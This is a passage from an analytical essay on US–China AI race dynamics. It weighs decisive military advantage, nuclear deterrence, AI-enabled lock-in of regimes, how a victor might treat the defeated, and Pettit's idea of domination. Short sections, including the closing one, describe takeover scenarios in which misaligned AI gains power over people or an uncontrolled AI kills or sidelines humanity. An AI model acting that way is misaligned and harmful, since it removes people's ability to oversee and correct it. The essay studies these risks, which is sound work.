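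Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough, because the leader could have AI far above human level while its rival's was still roughly at human level. The leader might then shut down its rival's armed forces by hacking them, before anyone had time to build new weapons. This is possible, but it relies on one surprise attack working everywhere at once. Most of the other weapons he describes would first have to be built and deployed. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design needs factories, production processes, trained users and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Automated factories would remove some of these delays, but only once they had been built.

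Alexander objects that most technologies aren't races. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies just had slightly worse planes, and Alexander expects AI to be more like the bombers. A country two years behind would have slightly worse AI, which it could improve by stealing the technology. He makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which a country six months behind could find that its rival had developed fusion power and starships overnight.

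His historical examples are less reassuring than they look, because electricity could not do research to improve itself, as AI might. The Gulf War also shows that a technological lead can be decisive even when both sides have the technology. Iraq had tanks and aircraft, but they were too far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum frame the question better with a ladder of AI capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some rung, a country can dominate everyone one rung below. Dominance may instead require a lead of 15 rungs, in which case a follower that stayed a few rungs behind would be safe from total defeat even if it never won.

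Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a lead of 15 rungs would be hard to get. Each advance may cost more than the last, while a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs, a shortcut called distillation. It can also steal the model outright. On a five-level scale of security, where the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, they put AI companies at about level two or three. If theft fails, a frightened rival could sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them. They don't consider any of this conclusive, since AI may also help companies protect themselves. (They also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Rendall, so it isn't independent support when that paper doubts a lasting lead too.)

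Aschenbrenner agrees about theft. He thinks China could trivially infiltrate American laboratories, and expects it to steal either the key algorithms or a finished model. He concludes that China could win, but a country that had lost could also recover the same way. The thief could run only as many copies of a stolen model as its chips allowed, so the two sides would not become equal. If the United States really has about seven times China's computing capacity, it could get more use from a stolen Chinese model than China could from a stolen American one.

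A very fast intelligence explosion gives the leader the best chance of a decisive lead, but the least time to check that each new AI is obedient. Alexander says that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs also expects doom, because nobody would have a chance to debug one AI before a far more powerful one replaced it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same argument more cautiously. So some scenarios that look like total defeat by a rival would be loss of control, and a state that counts them as defeats will race to prevent them even though racing makes them more likely.

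### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

To cancel a rival's deterrent, the winner would have to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons before they could be fired, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and the attacker couldn't rehearse it against the real targets. If there were 300 targets and the attacker had an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each one, it would still have a 26% chance of missing at least one.

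In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two guests say that even a strike that was 95% effective would leave Russia or China able to do unacceptable damage. Of 600 warheads, 30 would survive. Missile defence has the same problem. As evidence of how good defences can get, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the other 1% would have caused three nuclear explosions.

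The defender can also make the attacker's task harder, even without advanced AI. Fearon lists decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, and command systems disconnected from outside networks. If sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. A desperate state could even smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon acknowledges that these measures are dangerous too, and a world in which great powers hide bombs in each other's cities would be much less safe than today's.

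A cyberattack may work better for the attacker than a physical attack. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising the same interview, writes that command bunkers 700 metres underground are safe from AI-guided strikes, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are not. Some countries have systems designed to retaliate even if an attack cuts those connections. Fearon adds that an attack would probably disable a command network only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

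Fearon's argument is weaker on timing. Countermeasures work only if the defender installs them before the attacker is ready, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that strategic defence systems generally take a very long time to modify. If AI speeds up science enough, an opponent might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could fix the old ones. But the paper also mentions designs that the United States developed and never deployed, which don't share the present deterrent's weaknesses. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that military progress has so far been slow enough for rival states to protect their ability to retaliate, and that automated military research may make it too fast.

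The other gap is that Fearon admits he doesn't know what a state could do if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail its commanders or leaders, though he thinks such a state would then have worse problems than its nuclear weapons. He also doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence far beyond human understanding, and prefers to ask what it could not do. Rendall and colleagues object that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to be certain, but not a basis for estimating how likely the deterrent is to fail.

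A winner might also get much of what it wanted without defeating the loser's nuclear deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that small autonomous weapons could cause havoc without obviously crossing a nuclear red line. A government could believably threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but the threat would be much less believable if it were meant to prevent another power cut or the killing of another official. The winner could therefore wear down a nuclear-armed loser gradually. Even so, the United States and China would probably keep enough of a deterrent to prevent outright conquest, unless the winner gained a lead of many years' worth of progress before the loser could respond.

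A state with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States did not try to conquer the world when only it had nuclear weapons, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute this to ethical, political and normative constraints. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a few atomic bombs could destroy Soviet cities but could not occupy or govern them. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, sees occupation as the main difficulty. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to achieve its political goals. But it failed largely because occupying a hostile country kills soldiers and wears out the public's patience, and a winner with robot soldiers would lose far fewer people and need much less patience from the public.

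### Why rule backed by AI might not end

The harm from total defeat would also depend on how long it lasted. In a 2005 Econlib post about what became his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to relatively normal lives. In both countries, new leaders relaxed their predecessors' rule, and people could compare their lives with those in freer and richer countries.

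AI could weaken each of these causes of change. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire or may join a coup. Aschenbrenner imagines replacing them with millions of robots programmed to obey one person, and using AI with nearly perfect lie detection to check every citizen for disloyalty. If a regime ruled the whole world, its subjects would have no free country to envy or flee to. The ruler's death might not matter much either, because AI could keep following the ruler's instructions.

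Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), explain how this could continue far longer than any human institution has lasted. Computers can correct copying errors and store data in many places, so a regime's aims need not drift through reinterpretation by each generation. Written aims are always ambiguous, but the regime could also store AI systems that understood what its founders meant and could apply it to new situations. If the working copies began to change, it could reset them to the originals. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if no outside power could overthrow the regime, it could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years. They assume that somebody has learned to build AI that reliably pursues a given goal.

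Some people who take lock-in seriously are less confident. Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea in a series of essays about why this century may be the most important one, but he concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy". In *Stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks a regime would have to get through several unlikely steps, first dominating a large part of the world and then entrenching itself. A government worried about total defeat has already assumed the first step, so its remaining doubt is about entrenchment.

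The regime's own AI seems the most likely thing to end it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that misalignment could first appear in later, more powerful systems, long after the first AGI has proved safe. Even obedient AI could gradually take over as people handed it more decisions. A regime with no rivals could avoid some of this risk by refusing to build anything smarter than the AI it already trusted.

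On Econlib in 2008, Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate covers every route to such a government. A state deciding whether to race needs to know the chance of lasting tyranny if a rival already has a monopoly of force, which must be higher. Caplan also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring about lasting totalitarianism. Some proposals for ending the race, such as a single world authority that controls all advanced AI, carry the same risk.

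It isn't obvious how much lock-in should add to enmity. For the people alive at the time, a tyranny that lasts 80 years is nearly as bad as a permanent one. Lock-in matters more to a government that cares about later generations, but extinction would also deprive those generations of their future. Counting them makes both outcomes worse, so enmity, which is the ratio of the two losses, may not rise.

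### Putting the degrees together

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that whoever gets AGI first will dominate the other side completely, so second place is worth about nothing. This assumption simplifies a model but can greatly raise enmity. Suppose a government rates total defeat at 0.9, almost as bad as catastrophe. If it expects every defeat to be total, its enmity is 0.9. If it thinks milder defeats are more likely, its enmity should be the average badness of the possible defeats, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers below are invented and count a monopoly that the winner never uses as no worse than military inferiority.

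| Result of coming second | Badness | Probability | Badness × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller share of the economy | 0.05 | 50% | 0.025 |
| Military inferiority, deterrent intact | 0.3 | 35% | 0.105 |
| Total defeat | 0.9 | 15% | 0.135 |
| Enmity | | | 0.265 |

The government's view of total defeat hasn't changed, but its enmity has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.27, and its break-even risk in the simple gamble has fallen from 90% to about 27%. Its enmity is now below 0.39, the limit for a stable mutual pause between equals in Roussel and colleagues' model. A country without nuclear weapons might rate military inferiority at 0.7, which would put its enmity at about 0.41.

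Total defeat accounts for half of the 0.265 despite having only a 15% chance, so its probability matters more than the other two. One way to get 15% from Aschenbrenner's premises is to assume a 50% chance of a large lead, a 40% chance that the deterrent fails if there is such a lead, and a 75% chance that the winner is willing to use its power if both have happened. If the first two chances were 80% and 70%, the chance of total defeat would be 42%. With the milder outcomes in the same proportions as before, enmity would then be about 0.47, too high for a mutual pause.

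Multiplying probabilities like this can make total defeat look less likely than it is. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, and multiplying several moderately high probabilities soon produces a small number. The chain also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as the winner wearing down its rival without defeating its deterrent. An average may also be the wrong guide for a government that cares most about avoiding the worst case.

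Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust their payoffs for doubts about a decisive advantage, but only on the winner's side. In their initial prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They cut the 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous. Then, because they doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage, they cut the 4 to 3, so neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause, but leave the 0 unchanged. If winning is less likely to bring total control, though, losing is less likely to mean total defeat, and the 0 should rise as well. They mean the numbers only as a ranking, but if the 0 rose above 1, a state would do better to hold back even when its rival was racing.

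## How a winner with controlled AI might treat everyone else

If a rival wins completely, life in the defeated country depends on what the winner's leaders want and how much they would have to give up to be generous. Some people think life there could be quite comfortable.

### The argument for a comfortable defeat

*Beating China to ASI* (2025), a post meant to make people worry less about which country builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) first, makes a brief optimistic case. It argues that a leader who had conquered the world with AI would probably feel too secure to bother suppressing dissent, and would have little to gain from hurting people. Superhuman advisers would know how to improve people's lives, so a little altruism from the leader would be enough for things to turn out well. The post predicts that most leaders who aren't psychopaths would use near-absolute power mostly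 to help.

This argument assumes that superintelligence makes material comfort very cheap, that the winner wants at least some of the defeated to live well or gains nothing by harming them, and that a ruler whom nobody can overthrow has less need to repress people.

A winner might be able to make everyone else comfortable with a tiny share of its output. Suppose, for illustration, that AI and robots eventually let the winner produce a thousand times as much as the whole world does now. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, so the winder could give every American twice their present income for 0.05% of what it produced. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery puts China's foreign aid at 0.07% of its GDP. If China won and gave away the same share, its aid would equal 70% of what the whole world produces today.

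Land, energy and raw materials would still be scarce, however. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, AI systems might outcompete people for them. Entertainment could then be nearly free while necessities became unaffordable. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and a winner might prefer to use some of it for solar panels and data centres. Better technology could feed people from much less land, but the winner would still have to set some aside for them. A winner that wanted to keep people comfortable could probably do so with a small share of its resources.

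### Whether the winner would share

Many rulers can afford to look after their people but don't. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, attributes this to incentives. Governments and companies invest in people because those people earn them money or can threaten their power by voting or rebelling. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason, much as oil already does in some countries.

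Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people were extremely poor while the president's small circle kept the money.

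Oman's rulers seem to have been generous partly because they were afraid. Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare*, which examines Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, argues that threats of subversion lead the rulers of oil states to win over the population with welfare. This is a serious problem for the optimistic argument, which relies on the winner being secure. A ruler who no longer fears revolt has less reason to repress people but also less reason to buy their support. Drago and Laine expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to neglect their people, because revolt would no longer be a credible threat. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that governments today can't do too much harm to the communities their soldiers and police come from. A government that used robots instead wouldn't face this limit.

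Norway escaped the problem because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its citizens could insist on a share. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people are among the happiest in the world. People in a defeated country would have no vote in the winner's elections. They would be worse placed than the poor of an oil state, who at least live close enough to their rulers to put some pressure on them.

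The remaining motive for generosity would be altruism, perhaps with some pride in being seen as a good ruler. Governments do give foreign aid to people who can't vote for them, but they have always done so partly to win allies, which a winner with no rivals wouldn't need. Aid can also end abruptly, as it did for many recipients when the United States dismantled its aid agency in 2025. The sums in the previous example would be enormous only if the winner kept giving away the same share of its income once it had no strategic reason to give.

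The winner might harm a defeated country to take its land, as some colonists did. It would also have reason to fear that the country would build its own superintelligence, so it would probably ban advanced chips and some kinds of research there, and watch people closely enough to enforce the ban. Most people could live comfortably under such a ban, but they would not be running their own country.

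Some leaders might also enjoy cruelty, or think their enemies deserve it. A researcher replying to *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on a future led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), described a survey of attitudes to eternal punishment. About 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14% of American ones consistently endorsed it, agreeing for example that they would, if they could, create a system that made deserving people suffer unbearable pain forever. The researcher warned that online surveys are unreliable on such abstract questions, and other commenters doubted that all respondents had answered carefully. Still, the minority seems large enough in both countries that a leader could belong to it. *Beating China to ASI* treats the risk of a psychopath in power as the main concern when one person controls the AI, and concludes that this risk varies far more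 between leaders within each country than between the two countries. Even so, neglect seems the more likely danger, since it requires only that the winner be indifferent.

### Whether a secure ruler would relax

Delaney (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, explains why repression might ease. A government polices speech largely because it fears criticism will grow into revolt. If everyone knew revolt was impossible, because tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who turned violent, the government could leave its critics alone. Delaney holds this view tentatively. He notes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even when firmly in power, and that free speech is worth less to people if it can't change anything.

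China relaxed a good deal after Mao, but that may be poor evidence of how a secure ruler would behave. *Beating China to ASI* credits Deng Xiaoping with allowing more freedom than served his own interests. One reply is that the Party had lost its legitimacy through famine and the Cultural Revolution, and needed economic growth to survive. Deng allowed the freedoms that would produce growth, but when protesters asked for political freedom in 1989, he approved the crackdown on them. A ruler with superintelligence would not need to allow those freedoms to get growth.

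Stalin had already defeated his organised opponents when he began the Great Terror, in which the Soviet police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. He may have been much more frightened than he needed to be, and an honest AI adviser could have told him so. *Beating China to ASI* makes a similar point about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous attempt to industrialise. Officials misled Mao about harvests to please him, whereas a superintelligence would have less need to flatter its owner.

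Better information won't help when rulers repress people because they believe in the rules they enforce. After the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, they faced no rival that could overthrow them. They still banned girls from secondary school and later women from universities, though they needed neither ban to stay in power.

AI would also make repression easier, so a ruler who needed it less might still use more of it. Oil states are a discouraging precedent here too, since governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to violate basic rights more often. A secure winner would probably drop some of the repression that exists only to prevent revolt, but its security would give it no reason to drop rules about religion, sex, history or how people talk about its leaders.

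### Delaney's view of a Chinese-led future

Delaney works in international AI governance and is not American. He asks whether he prefers an American lead only because he has more American friends than Chinese ones. He mostly takes a utilitarian view, judging a future by how well the people in it live. He says the outcome would look considerably worse to someone who valued democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake.

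Delaney first discounts some common objections to the Party. He calls its persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs deeply tragic, but argues that the persecution of minorities this century would have little effect on the total value of a future with trillions of people. He expects nearly everybody in a future the Party controlled to be culturally Han Chinese, either because it had brutally assimilated the minorities or because few of them would take part in settling space. He thinks speech might become somewhat freer. Central planning might also work better, because a superintelligence could process the information that markets now handle, and could at least avoid another Great Leap Forward. He tentatively concludes that the average person would live fairly well, perhaps better than many pessimists expect.

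(The first of these steps is hard to accept as reassurance for a defeated country. A Tibetan is unlikely to be comforted that there will be few Tibetans, and Americans or Australians in a world the Party controlled would be minorities themselves.)

Delaney mainly objects that such a future would miss most of the good it could have contained. Over recent centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously. His impression is that most of this change began in the West, and he expects an open society to be more likely to discover what our own morality still gets wrong. If the future contains vast numbers of animals or digital minds, it will matter greatly whether the people in charge care about them. He mentions that China came last of 24 countries in charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP against 1.44% for the United States, but doesn't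 put much weight on this. He blames the Party's system of government rather than Chinese culture, because Taiwan has a similar cultural heritage and a far more liberal society.

Delaney also thinks a Chinese lead would make loss of control more likely. China is behind, so if it did get ahead, its lead would probably be narrow and both sides would be racing recklessly. The United States might have a large enough lead to slow down, although he isn't sure that it would. He is unsure how a Chinese lead would affect the risk of war. He still prefers an American lead. In the discussion, he says he is fairly confident it would be better by his values, but quite uncertain how much better.

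Some replies challenge Delaney's picture of China. One commenter suggests that a nominally communist party might share AI's wealth more widely than American companies would. Delaney answers that the state might stop looking after people once they were no longer economically useful, unless they had political power. He thinks the Party would probably still provide for them, but he would be more surprised if the United States let its citizens become destitute than if China did. Another commenter finds it odd to assume that today's values would last, since Chinese leaders have changed their worldview several times in the past century. Delaney replies that superintelligence could let leaders make their values permanent, a danger known as lock-in. Others question his low opinion of Chinese moral philosophy. Mohism, an ancient Chinese school, resembled utilitarianism in its concern for everybody's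 good, and Delaney admits that his comparison rests mainly on impressions.

Enmity depends heavily on whether one uses his conclusion about welfare or his conclusion about lost progress. Suppose an American judges futures only by how well people live, and values an American-led future at 100, a Chinese-led one at 80 and extinction at 0. Their enmity is then 0.2. If the same person counts everything the future might achieve, and thinks a Chinese-led future would achieve only a tenth of it, the values become 100, 10 and 0, and enmity rises to 0.9.

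But the second calculation assumes that an American victory would lead to the best possible future. If it achieved only 15% of what is possible, the values would be 15, 10 and 0, and enmity would fall to about 0.33. According to one participant in the forum discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, people who say a Chinese victory would be worse are worried mainly about a less valuable far future, rather than a higher chance of AI takeover. They therefore need to say how much moral progress they expect from their own side.

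One reply to Delaney accepts that the Chinese government is worse for people's welfare than most liberal democracies, but argues that raising international tension to stop China could still do much more harm than good. Delaney's essay doesn't show otherwise, because it compares two winners, and a state deciding whether to race also has to consider what the race itself might cause.

### Chinese or American AGI

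People had already argued at length about the same question on the forum LessWrong. In April 2025, Tomás B. asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* why someone who was neither American nor Chinese should prefer an AGI that served the United States government (USG) to one that served the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Tomás B. complained that people in the AI industry treated the answer as obvious, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system.

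People who favoured the United States mostly pointed to its institutions. Erich Grunewald argued that American courts, voters, journalists and charities could stop someone from seizing power with an early AGI, and that the world would be more likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions. Jackson Wagner thought the repression in Xinjiang was worse than anything the United States had done to its own citizens, though he gave Xi Jinping some credit for campaigns against poverty and corruption. Another commenter preferred the United States because it had let most countries go their own way even when it had extreme military dominance.

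Several commenters doubted that American institutions would survive. One, sanyer, argued that checks and balances would fail against whichever group controlled a superintelligence. Thane Ruthenis thought earlier administrations might have gone on behaving democratically out of habit, but the current one was much more willing to push against the limits on its power. The argument from institutions is strongest for the years before superintelligence, when courts and voters could still influence who would control it, and weaker for predicting how the winner would behave afterwards.

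A commenter called Ben preferred American values but thought that the belief in their universality made domination of the world by a single power more likely. He suggested that an American AI might regard democracy as right for everyone and feel obliged to impose it, whereas a Chinese AI might regard Chinese values as suitable for China and leave foreigners to customs it considered inferior, as long as those foreigners posed no threat.

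Panickssery makes a similar case at more length. China has one foreign military base, while the United States has more than 700. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has almost no history of backing coups or crusading for an ideology abroad. Panickssery concludes that Americans have little evidence that China would use AI to overthrow their government.

Commenters objected that a country can conquer much of the world by attacking one neighbour after another, and that the essay originally overlooked Taiwan. China has fought wars in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam since 1949. Panickssery also acknowledges that in 1895 the United States had a tiny army and seemed equally uninterested in Europe. A country that lacks the means to dominate others may look peaceful whatever its leaders want. One reply to the essay says that China would obviously take over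 the world if it could do so with little effort or risk. But taking over need not mean interfering in daily life, so China's lack of missionary zeal is still some reason to expect less interference from a Chinese winner.

In December 2025, *Beating China to ASI* considered several political futures and found a clear reason to prefer an American victory in only one, where superintelligence hardly changed how governments worked. Its author thought this future was the least likely and ended up slightly preferring the United States. A June 2026 LessWrong post asked whether a Chinese win would be much worse. Its author started with the usual view that it would, but ended up ambivalent. The author expected each country to share its future wealth much as it shares its wealth now, which would lead to oligarchy in either case, though perhaps a less bad one under the United States. A commenter replied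 that the post had neglected the possibility that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity, and the author agreed that this part was thin.

Participants in these debates mostly exchange impressions, and few claim to be experts on China. But the debates do show how much the case for an American victory depends on who is judging it.

### How an American victory looks from elsewhere

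A Chinese official can find plenty of American writing that favours ending Communist rule. *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy* (Kristol and Kagan, 1996) called for a US strategy to contain, influence and eventually change the government in Beijing. Panickssery suspects that some Americans fear losing the AI race partly because AI would let that government protect itself, ending the chance to overthrow it. An American victory could mean prison or worse for the official, so Communist leaders may have a higher enmity than the people they govern.

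An ordinary Chinese citizen might or might not gain from the Party's fall. Americans could help to build a stable democracy, as they did in Japan after 1945, or leave chaos behind, as in Iraq after 2003. Superintelligent planning should make chaos less likely. But Americans would decide Chinese citizens' future without giving them a vote, and many Chinese would feel humiliated even if their lives improved. The winner might not be generous here either, because an American government would have no economic need for 1.4 billion foreigners, and a few of its citizens might control the AI.

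People in other countries would be subject to a foreign power whether the United States or China won. According to one reply to *Beating China to ASI*, an American winner would be better for them because foreigners can become American. The United States naturalises nearly a million people a year, whereas China grants citizenship to almost nobody without Chinese ancestry. If a superintelligence served the nation that built it, outsiders who could join that nation would benefit. But the United States could close its borders, and even with open ones it could not make citizens of most of the world.

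The institutions that make the United States look like the safer winner mainly protect Americans. American intelligence agencies can already collect foreigners' communications abroad without the individual warrants they generally need to target Americans. A Russian emigrant in the discussion of *China Derangement Syndrome* thinks that either the United States or China would treat him badly if that suited its interests. He noticed that the AI company Anthropic had refused to help with mass *domestic* surveillance, a refusal that did not protect him. When he said so, several Americans told him he should be more willing to accept American surveillance.

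### Benevolent hegemony

Americans who think others would welcome their victory often have something like the 1990s in mind. Kristol and Kagan wanted the United States to exercise "benevolent global hegemony", and defined a hegemon as a leader with "preponderant influence and authority over all others in its domain". A benevolent hegemon uses its power partly for other countries' good, and those countries keep their own governments but generally follow its lead. Kristol and Kagan argued that most major powers preferred this to the alternatives, and that America's allies feared its withdrawal more than its dominance.

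The Quincy Institute's *Robert Kagan's Selective Memory* (2022) objects that this is empire under a more polite name. According to the essay, Kagan's later writing describes hegemony as involving "willing submission" rather than domination or exploitation. Countries that the United States has invaded, or whose governments it has helped overthrow, would probably reject that description.

Some submission was willing, as shown by countries' ability to withdraw it. France left NATO's military command in 1966, and the Philippine Senate voted in 1991 to end the lease on a large American naval base. The United States disliked both decisions but accepted them. A winner with superintelligence could easily overrule such decisions. It might choose not to, but nobody would know whether a country was following it willingly, because refusal would be futile.

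### Dominant powers in the past

People often cite the American nuclear monopoly as an example of restraint. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States could have demanded almost anything from the Soviet Union under threat of atomic attack. Instead, it proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms the Soviet Union rejected. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning but relied on cargo planes to feed the city.

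Besides the moral and political restraints that other writers emphasise, the United States had practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and a war could have left the Soviet army in control of western Europe. A state whose AI could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself would not face that danger. The American case therefore shows that a democracy may decline to start a terrible war for supremacy, but not that it would decline supremacy it could gain with little loss.

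Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the nuclear monopoly also lasted just four years, and an article from the Lowy Institute questions whether coming second in nuclear weapons made much difference during the Cold War. If it didn't, that was partly because the United States allowed the Soviet Union to catch up. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks people who want to race what good it does to reach AGI first and then stand by while rivals do the same. A winner that wants to keep its monopoly can't copy the restraint of the 1940s. It has to stop other countries from building their own AI, by force if necessary, though it could be generous in other ways.

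The occupations of Germany and Japan come closer to complete subordination, since both countries surrendered unconditionally. At first, the United States ordered its commander in Germany to do little to revive the economy beyond what was needed to prevent disease and unrest. It changed this policy in 1947 and later sent Marshall Plan aid. In Japan, American officials drafted a new constitution in about a week. They also supported votes for women and gave tenant farmers the chance to own land, but censored criticism of the occupation. Japan regained its independence in 1952, though the United States kept Okinawa until 1972. Within a generation, West Germans and Japanese were richer and freer than they had ever been.

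East Germans lost the same war but were occupied by the Soviet Union, which dismantled many of their factories, helped install a one-party state and sent tanks against protesters in 1953. The contrast is good evidence that a defeated people's fate depends heavily on who defeats them.

The United States also had practical reasons to be generous when it occupied countries such as Germany. It wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union, and it wanted to bring its soldiers home. A winner with superintelligence would have no rival left and could use robots as a garrison, so it would have less reason to rebuild a defeated country or to leave it. But the Allies were generous even though they had just fought the deadliest war in history and had much to avenge. A state that won an AI race without a war might feel much less hatred towards the people it had defeated.

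Colonial history has more cases of rulers who had far better weapons than their subjects and little fear of them. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as his personal property from 1885 to 1908. His agents took hostages and killed people to make villagers collect rubber, and the population probably fell by millions, though historians dispute the number. A winner with robots would not need forced labour, so it would have no reason to repeat this particular atrocity.

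Colonists who wanted land and had little use for local labour could be even more destructive. Several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived in Tasmania when British settlement began in 1803. By the mid-1830s, violence and disease had left a few hundred at most, and the colonial government had moved most of the survivors to a smaller island. This is the more worrying comparison if AI makes people's labour worthless while their land remains valuable.

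Neglect could also kill on an enormous scale. More than five million people died in the Indian famine of 1876 to 1878, while merchants kept exporting grain and British officials held down spending on relief. India has had no famine of that size since independence. The economist Amartya Sen attributes this largely to elections and a free press, through which the public can punish governments that let people starve. Cheap food would make such neglect less likely under superintelligence, but the defeated, like Indians under British rule, would depend on a government they couldn't punish.

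The British Empire also spent money and lives suppressing the slave trade, and Panickssery cites its campaign against slavery as an example of a great power acting on ideology rather than self-interest. Empires have been capable of both kinds of behaviour, sometimes in the same decade. But none was as far ahead of its subjects as a state with superintelligence might be, and all needed local soldiers, clerks or taxpayers at least some of the time, so their history can't establish how a winner would behave once it needed nobody. It does suggest that the kindest winners had decent institutions at home and also needed the people they had beaten. An AI winner might have decent institutions without that need.

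### Living at a master's mercy

Some philosophers would say that the winner had wronged the people it ruled even if it were certain to be kind. Philip Pettit gives the best-known version of this view in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that people who are left alone are still not free if someone has the power to interfere with their choices at will. He calls his conception of freedom "freedom as non-domination" and traces it to a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome.

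Pettit thinks a slave with a kindly master is plainly not free, even if the master never beats the slave or gives an unwelcome order. The master could interfere at any moment, and the slave has to watch the master's moods, avoid certain subjects and stay in favour. So for Pettit, freedom requires more than the absence of interference. Laws interfere with what people do, but they don't dominate people in this way if those people can control and contest them. Pettit later applied the same idea to relations between states.

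A defeated country under a generous superpower would be in much the same position as the slave of a kind master. The winner might give its people ten times their present income and let them elect their own mayors, but it could take back either whenever it liked. More wealth wouldn't change this, and neither would promises to share the gains if nobody could enforce them. The defeated would need some power of their own, such as a veto over how the winner used its AI or a nuclear deterrent that still worked, and in that case their defeat would not be total.

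Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, think freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly remain kind takes away very little of it. But even on their view, power that lasts a long time is dangerous. If a kind regime has a 1% chance of turning cruel each year, the chance that it does so within a century is about 63%. AI might reduce that risk by making a kind ruler's wishes permanent, but it could do the same for a cruel ruler.

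Thomas Simpson objects that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Any large enough group of citizens could band together and overpower someone, so on a strict reading nobody is ever free. A defender of Pettit can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that it matters how many people would have to cooperate to abuse their power. In a democracy, millions of citizens or thousands of officials would have to cooperate, while the owner of an obedient superintelligence might need nobody else.

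Pettit's argument doesn't establish how much domination should add to enmity. Small countries already have neighbours that could overpower them, and most of their citizens don't regard this as anywhere near as bad as extinction. People in a country that has governed itself for centuries might mind much more. The objection also applies whoever wins. An American victory would put Chinese citizens at a master's mercy, and most Americans too if only a few people controlled the AI. A kindly AI that answered to nobody would raise the same problem. Someone who accepts Pettit's view therefore has reason to fear total defeat, even by a generous rival, and to avoid seeking total victory.

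## Why losing control might be worse, and when it might not

Total defeat could mean anything from a comfortable life under foreign rule to something like Leopold's Congo. Loss of control covers an even wider range of outcomes, though people who compare it with defeat often consider only extinction.

### What an uncontrolled AI might do

An AI might kill everyone to stop people from interfering with its plans, or as a side effect of carrying them out. To illustrate the second possibility, Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in an area that a hydroelectric project will flood.

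People might instead survive but have no power over the AI. If it considered them harmless, it might leave them some land, much as people leave reserves for gorillas. They could live there for centuries, but they couldn't stop the AI from taking the land if it later found a use for it.

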